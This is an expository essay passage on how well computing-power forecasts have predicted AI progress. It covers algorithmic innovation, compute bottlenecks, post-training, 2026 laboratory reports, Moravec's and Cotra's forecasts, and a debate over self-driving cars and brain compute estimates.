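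Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight graphics chips. The supercomputer of 2008 could have run them in a day and a half. Ten $500 graphics cards of the type used to train AlexNet could have run them in about three months at 30 percent of peak speed, if the networks had fitted in their memory. The published experiments were therefore within reach of a university group by 2012. The group would have lacked the idea, and perhaps the compute to test all the other ideas it would have tried first.

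The main gap in Barnett's catalogue is that it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models. The costs of developing new methods are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips. This estimate counts every innovation equally, but half of the innovations may provide much more or much less than half of the progress.

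Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most valuable methods need large machines. Three methods that help at any scale reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 3.5 in a model with 165 million parameters. Josephson estimates that the transformer reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed to offer little when its inventor tested it on small models in 2019, but it became important once models grew.

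Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s. OpenAI's spending supports Josephson's reply. Most of its research compute budget in 2024 did not go to final training runs, and it would have had little reason to spend so much on experiments if it could learn enough from cheap ones.

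Economists frame this question as whether researchers can substitute for experiment compute. If they can, a laboratory short of chips can hire more people and design its experiments more carefully. If the two work only in combination, extra researchers will have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that a 2025 study of how laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive. Staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the total supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so there are few cases in which one grew without the other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers what they could achieve with twice as much of either.

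### Human feedback and checkable tasks

A model trained only on web text continues a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers use human judgments to train it further. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the model writes several answers to a request and people choose the best. A second network learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the model so that the second network scores its answers highly. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect.

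For some tasks, a computer can judge the model's answers by running a program to see whether it works or by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its own games in much the same way.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will produce about 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, but a model that solves it once in a million attempts will probably produce none. Millidge attributes the recent success of reinforcement learning partly to better models, which now succeed often enough to learn from their attempts. Epoch AI suggests that the same training would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers could have thought of this method earlier, but they needed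 larger models to make it useful.

Post-training now drives much of the progress in language models. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training, although more compute for initial training still helps. It lists data and energy as possible bottlenecks before 2030.

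Data is harder to gather for work that no program can check. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid progress but not stop it.

### What laboratories reported in 2026

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

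If a shortage of programmers had been holding DeepMind back, a large supply of AI-written code should have sped up its progress. The report is therefore evidence that something else was scarce, and compute is an obvious candidate. Human judgment may also have been scarce, because about 88 percent of the code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

Seven weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI's contribution grew during the autumn, or if it helped DeepMind release models sooner without changing the longer-term trend. The October report deserves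 more weight because it relied on measurements.

Other laboratories reported that AI was doing more of their research. Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who consider such figures hard to interpret. OpenAI announced in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Using AI to do research doesn't remove the need for chips, since the models run on chips that could otherwise run experiments.

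Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that AI could keep accelerating its own development without any growth in staff or training compute only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the recent figure at about 9 percent and rising.

### Developers with fewer chips

Developers who lack chips offer another test of whether better methods can replace hardware. DeepSeek faced US export controls on advanced chips when it trained DeepSeek-V3, an *open-weight* model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, according to Josephson. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, also open-weight, took 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100.

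DeepSeek therefore used an eleventh as many chip hours and still produced a model close to the best of its time. Josephson credits a mixture-of-experts design, lower-precision arithmetic and a more compact way of storing earlier tokens. Barnett attributes 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek itself, although that count may be high because developers tend to cite their own work.

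Barnett infers that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival countries. Josephson expects the controls to slow it, because DeepSeek's most effective methods work best at large scale. DeepSeek's final training run alone would have used 2,000 chips for about two months, so the company was short of hardware only compared with the richest companies.

Developers with fewer chips can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI thinks this may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. In an early experiment, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation helps followers catch up with less compute, but the first developer to reach a new level of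 capability still needs enough for the larger training run.

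## How well forecasts from computing power have done

People who forecast AI from computing power have usually predicted fairly well when hardware would reach a given level of computing power. But their estimates of how much a task needs have sometimes been wrong by factors of thousands, and the capability has often arrived years after the hardware.

### The cases compared

In the table below, hardware is "ready" once a well-funded group could have bought machines fast enough for the method that eventually worked. An asterisk marks an entry based on judgement, and a dash marks a case without a well-known dated forecast.

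| Capability | Forecast from computing power | Hardware ready | Capability came | Gap in years | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following on motorways | Dickmanns, 1975: fast enough processors between 1995 and 2005 | 1987 to 1995* | 1987 to 1995 | About 0* | Nothing, since hardware set the date |
| Chess champion | Hsu and colleagues, 1990: perhaps 1992 | 1995 to 1997* | 1997 | 0 to 2* | Chip design, chess knowledge |
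| Desert driving | – | Before 2004* | 2005 | More than 1* | Software, test driving |
| Recognising photographs | – | 2010 | 2012 | 2 | Labelled pictures, training methods |
| Go champion | Hsu, 2007: within ten years | 2012* | 2016 | 4* | Learned networks |
| Protein structures | IBM, 1999: a petaflop computer in about 2005 | About 2015* | 2020 | About 5* | Network design, protein sequences |
| Language at GPT-3's level | – | About 2015* | 2020 | About 5* | The transformer, text |
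| Waymo's public driverless taxis | – | 2018 or earlier* | 2020 | 2 or more* | Software, validation |
| Tesla's driverless taxis | Tesla, 2016: the hardware is already in the cars | 2023* | 2026* | 3* | Software, validation |

Most of the gaps are five years or less, but the hardware dates rely on hindsight, so the short gaps are weaker evidence for forecasting from hardware than they seem. In 1999 nobody could have calculated that predicting protein structures would take the computers of about 2015, because the network design that made those computers sufficient didn't exist yet.

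Forecasters had to work with the methods they knew, and their accuracy varied widely. Dickmanns's date for live video was about right, although he had picked a task to suit the processors he expected. Hsu's date for chess was five years too early. He was right about when a program would win at Go, but not about how. Tesla promised full autonomy for 2018, about eight years before its taxis drove without a human. Anyone who expected Blue Gene to solve protein structure on schedule would have been 15 years too early.

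The chess forecast came closer than the protein forecast because Hsu's team already had a machine that beat grandmasters and was predicting how a faster version would play. Hardly anyone had folded a protein by simulation in 1999, so the Blue Gene forecast also depended on the method working.

The table leaves out capabilities that haven't arrived, and some of those may have the longest gaps. Driverless operation in customers' Teslas is one example. If AI4 is as good as Tesla says, the hardware has been ready since 2023.

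### Moravec's forecasts

Moravec applied this reasoning to human intelligence as a whole. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, reviews thirty years of his own estimates:

| Date of estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | When computers would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | In a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030 |
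| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

The prices and dates for 1988 come from a passage of Moravec's book *Mind Children* that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted in 2021. Moravec himself remembered the smaller machine as costing $10,000.

Moravec based his first estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain on a comparison between switching in the brain and switching in circuits. He based the later two, from 1988 and 1998, on the retina. In 1998 he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, which made the estimate ten times higher. The forecast date stayed at about 2030 only because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster, so the agreement between the 1988 and 1998 forecasts isn't independent support for either.

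The hardware arrived on time or early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations per second, which met the 1988 forecast for supercomputers several years early. In 2017 a graphics card could do about 11 trillion FLOP per second and cost about $700, not including the rest of the computer. Hardware 3, which Tesla put into its cars from 2019, is rated at 144 trillion operations per second, slightly above the 1998 figure for a whole brain. These are low-precision operations, so the comparison is rough.

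It is less clear when Moravec expected human-level intelligence. An essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky includes an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec predicts it for about 2010. In the comments, Christiano called this uncharitable, because the book's statement about 2010 concerns only the supercomputer. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found a section in the book called "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, and a suggestion that machines would surpass humans in every important way within 50 years. The pseudonymous writer gwern added that Moravec treated hardware as a precondition for research and didn't say how long the research would take.

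Moravec's hardware forecast therefore did well, but it is too early for a final judgment on his forecast for intelligence. In the same comments, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, judged in 2021 that AI was "definitely years behind" Moravec's expectations. But he thought the forecasting method looked fairly good for such a hard problem, because an AI boom was happening at roughly the amounts of computing power Moravec had indicated.

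Moravec's main opponent in the 1970s did worse. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. He joked that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Those computers ran at about 1 MIPS, and fifty years of better methods haven't produced anything close to human vision at that speed. Even Stockfish plays only like a club player at 4.3 MIPS. A future method could still prove McCarthy right, but his view did not help predict what happened.

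### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a more elaborate forecast of when *transformative AI* would arrive. The term usually means AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

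Cotra's method had three steps:

1. Estimate the training compute that such an AI would need, using several comparisons with biology. One started from the computing power of a human brain. Another added up the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution.
2. Forecast how fast the largest training runs would grow, and how much better algorithms would reduce the compute needed.
3. Find the year when the two meet, giving more weight to the more plausible comparisons.

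Alexander checked the second step six years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a comparison that John Crox had made with Epoch AI's data:

| Yearly growth | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

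The figure of 2.8 follows from the other two in its column. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Kokotajlo reports that Cotra gave even odds that 10³⁵ would be enough with the methods of 2020. Closing that trillionfold gap takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year, but about 12 years at 10.7 times. Cotra's full model is more complicated, but this difference in growth rates explains why her dates now look late. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a related model by Tom Davidson, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

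Cotra had evidence of faster progress but discounted it. One study had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. She expected slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise something nobody has built, and it might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

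Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was the wrong test, because by 2019 the task was easy and left little room for improvement, while progress on the hardest tasks is faster. He may be right, but the comparison depends on Epoch AI's estimate of threefold progress a year. Patel and Han's controlled experiments with small language models found a factor of 1.57 a year. Combined with the observed growth in training compute, that figure implies that effective compute would grow about 5.7 times a year and take 16 years to reach the same trillionfold increase. Cotra's rate was too low by either estimate, but not necessarily by enough to make her model 20 years late.

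Her forecast hasn't failed yet, because the earliest date in it is 2031, but its uncertainty looks too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the model should have used ranges rather than single values for important quantities such as algorithmic progress. A range that included threefold growth would have given much more weight to the early 2030s.

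### Whether brains say anything about dates

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected to the whole approach. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first on a graph, and not knowing either of the other two is enough to ruin the prediction.

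Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computing power to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argues that the same is true of how they use calculations, and that comparing their calculations seems reasonable only because people know so little about how brains calculate.

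The analogy is less convincing for Moravec's retina estimate, which compared nerve tissue with programs that did the same job. Nobody has a comparable program for most of what the rest of the brain does, so Yudkowsky's objection is much harder to answer there.

Shulman replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that hardware still narrows the range. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour devoted to AI has grown by only a few. It is therefore the largest change among the inputs and deserves the most attention in a forecast. He also argued that:

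- the computation used by evolution makes extremely high estimates of the requirement unlikely;
- human-level intelligence from less computing power than an insect's brain is unlikely too;
- a rapid increase in spending covers many of the remaining possibilities within a short time, so the chance of success should be higher during that period;
- if computing power then stops growing, the chance of success in each later year should fall.

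The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy objected that no plausible increase in computing power would let Deep Blue's search method match AlphaGo. Another commenter, Mark Xu, replied that each algorithm benefits from extra computing power only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly raise that point. On this view, researchers find a better algorithm whenever the old one stops benefiting, so progress still follows hardware.

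Go fits Xu's account only partly. Monte Carlo tree search and then learned networks let programs use more computing power, but hardware had been improving for decades before either appeared. Kosoy asked how anyone could know in advance that the next algorithm would come soon, and Xu's model does not guarantee that it will.

Shulman has made at least one successful forecast with this kind of reasoning. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he recalls betting that AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol. He based the bet largely on the earlier trend in Go programs and DeepMind's huge increase in spending. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion when he made it, so the method was known and he was forecasting only a few months ahead.

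Fast growth in computing power also reduces how much an error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast date. If the requirement is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 and computing power doubles every year, the date is uncertain by about ten years. If computing power grows 3.6-fold every year, the date is uncertain by a little more than five. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, since the requirement depends on methods that nobody has found, but misestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of ten matters less than many readers assume.

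### The 2023 dispute about driving

In June 2023 driving became the test case for a very different brain estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, considered AI that could do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held. The first five concern technology:

| Condition | Probability |
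|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |

Together these give about 1 percent. The chance of avoiding wars, pandemics, regulation and other disruptions lowers the total to 0.4 percent.

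The lowest number depends mainly on computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the computing power of a human brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, a million to ten million times Moravec's 1998 estimate. A reader who tried different inputs in the calculator accompanying their forum post found the result surprisingly sensitive to this figure.

In his reply about driving, Christiano first objected to how the paper used the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence. He argued that inadequate algorithms alone would explain the delay, as would computers that were much too slow, so the delay couldn't be evidence for a further obstacle, such as AI being unable to learn quickly.

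He then turned their figures into a prediction:

1. The paper gave a 60 percent chance of having the algorithms and, as he read it, about a 20 percent chance that they would be 1,000 times as efficient as a brain of 10²⁰ FLOP per second.
2. Multiplying these gives a 12 percent chance that by 2043 a computer with 10¹⁷ FLOP per second could do what a brain does.
3. Driving uses perception, prediction, planning and control. If that is a tenth of a brain, driving would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second even in this favourable case.
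4. Self-driving cars use about 10¹⁴.

Given the paper's estimates, it should therefore have been astonishing if self-driving cars worked and uninformative if they failed. Without the thousandfold gain in efficiency, matching a tenth of a brain would take 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which is 100,000 times the computing power Christiano thought cars had.

Ted Sanders, replying for the paper, called this an "excellent argument" but resisted its conclusion. (The replies are his, since they link to driving forecasts on his website.) He denied having claimed that existing computers were too slow to drive, and Christiano accepted that he had inferred this himself.

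Sanders also questioned the assumed share of the brain that driving uses. Driving a few mapped routes might use 0.1 percent of a brain, while driving anywhere might use 10 percent. Self-driving cars still couldn't cope well with crowded car parks, unusual signs, heavy snow or a firefighter waving them past a burning vehicle, and handling these situations might take orders of magnitude more computing power.

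His other answer was that a network can do more with less on-board compute if its makers train it longer and on more data. Driving on 10¹⁴ FLOP per second after millions of real miles and billions of simulated ones is much less impressive than doing so after 100 miles. Sanders suggested that 10¹² might be enough with a billion real miles and a trillion simulated ones. This is a good reason not to infer how much computing power general intelligence needs from the speed of a car's computer, because for many jobs nobody could collect that much experience.

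Finally, Sanders tried the paper's method on driving. Starting from 1 percent of a brain, he widened the estimate to between 10¹⁴ and 10²³ FLOP per second and concluded that 10¹⁴ would have been surprising but not shocking. This is his weakest answer, because a range that spans a factor of a billion would include almost any plausible answer and wouldn't have helped a carmaker choose a computer.

### The argument tested on the cars of 2026

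Tesla's driverless taxis run on AI4, which Musk says is three to eight times as fast as Hardware 3. That would be between about 4 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations per second. Christiano's figure for cars was therefore somewhat low, but the taxis still work with roughly a tenth or less of the 10¹⁶ that he derived from the paper's favourable case.

The next table compares the two Tesla computers with several published estimates of a whole brain's computing power. The Kurzweil figure is the one Yudkowsky's essay attributes to him.

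| Estimate | Operations per second | Brains in Hardware 3 | Brains in AI4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 14 | 43 to 115 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 1.4 | 4 to 12 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.007 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | At most 0.0000014 | At most 0.000012 |

A car with Hardware 3 can do more arithmetic than a whole human brain needs by Moravec's later estimate, but it still needs a human to supervise its driving. This is partly because its memory is slow. The methods of 2026 may also be less efficient than a brain, or Moravec's estimate may be too low.

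The estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looks wrong in the other direction, by a much larger factor. Sanders could fairly reply that the taxis of 2026 still don't do everything a human driver does. Tesla limits where its taxis operate, and Waymo's cars in California stop for advice about every 200 miles. But even if the missing abilities need 100 times as much computing power as AI4 has, the total would be at most about 10¹⁷, a hundredth of what their estimate implies for a tenth of the brain. The estimate can be right only if driving uses a very small share of the brain or if training can replace nearly all of the on-board compute.

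Neither man's record on dates matched his view of computing power. In 2017, Christiano expected the public to be able to hail a self-driving taxi in 10 to 20 US cities by mid-2023. The actual number was 0 or 1, and he lost a bet on it. Waymo reached 14 cities in 2026, so his forecast was about three years early. Sanders correctly predicted in 2018 that self-driving taxis would come years before self-driving cars for private buyers, that no self-driving car would be on sale to private buyers by 2025, and that the taxi service would spread slowly from city to city. None of these predictions depended on how much computing power a brain has.

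Sanders also said in advance what would change his mind. He roughly expected driverless taxis across the United States by 2030, with few private driverless cars and little service abroad. He would take rapid expansion into all countries as strong evidence that human-level AI was closer than he thought. The record so far is closer to what he expected than to rapid worldwide expansion, though there are four years left.

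### Learning to drive in tens of hours

A teenager can learn to drive in tens of hours, while companies developing self-driving cars have spent billions of dollars and recorded billions of miles. The ability to learn a lot from little experience is called *sample efficiency*. People who think AI lacks an important algorithm often point to driving, because the cars have far more experience than any human and still struggle with unfamiliar situations.

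The usual reply is that the teenager has already learned a lot that helps before the first lesson. Christiano notes that people learning to drive rely on skills such as walking, and that an AI can also learn from related tasks first. Waymo's study of scaling laws used 447,000 hours of driving, about 9,000 times as much as 50 hours of lessons but only about five times the roughly 93,000 hours that a 16-year-old has been awake. Few of those waking hours involved traffic, so the fair comparison lies somewhere between these two ratios. Evolution also gave the teenager a brain suited to moving around.

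In the forum discussion, Sanders argued more specifically that AlphaGo Zero could learn Go in three days because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and tell who won. Simulated streets, however, differ from real ones, and learning about real driving mistakes takes test drivers, people to label recordings or, at worst, a collision. A carmaker has to put each new version on the road, collect its failures and retrain it, and more processors speed up only the retraining.

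Poor sample efficiency explains well why driving took longer than Go, but it is weaker evidence about what self-driving cars will eventually be able to do. It means a system needs more data to learn, but a company with a large fleet can collect that data and copy what the system learns to every car. Waymo and Tesla reached driverless operation without a system that can learn to drive from as little practice as a teenager needs. Better sample efficiency would help most in places and situations where neither company has much data.

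### Whether breakthroughs follow datasets

The scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argues that AI breakthroughs follow the release of the right dataset more closely than the invention of the right algorithm. If he is right, forecasters should pay more attention to new datasets than to new chips or algorithms.

Photograph recognition fits the rule best. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, three years after a 2009 paper described the dataset and 23 years after researchers began using convolutional networks to recognize digits in 1989. Language models also give the rule some support, since newer text accounted for about two-thirds of the gain that Patel and Han measured.

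Other cases in the table don't fit. Protein prediction improved between 2018 and 2020 because of a new network design, with only modestly more structures to learn from. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Dickmanns's vans followed motorways without a large dataset. Tesla's fleet passed the 10 billion miles that Musk had called necessary, but customers' cars still needed supervision.

Whether the rule succeeds or fails for AlexNet also depends on which algorithm is treated as the key one. AlexNet relied on dropout, which appeared only in 2012. If dropout is the key algorithm, it came less than a year before the breakthrough, and the dataset came three years before it.

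Wissner-Gross's rule is most useful for tasks where people have to label or select the examples, because that work can take years and outsiders can observe it. The rule is much less useful where a program can generate its own experience. Like the hardware dates in the table, the right dataset is easiest to identify afterwards. ImageNet was publicly known in 2010, but few vision researchers expected a neural network to make the best use of it.
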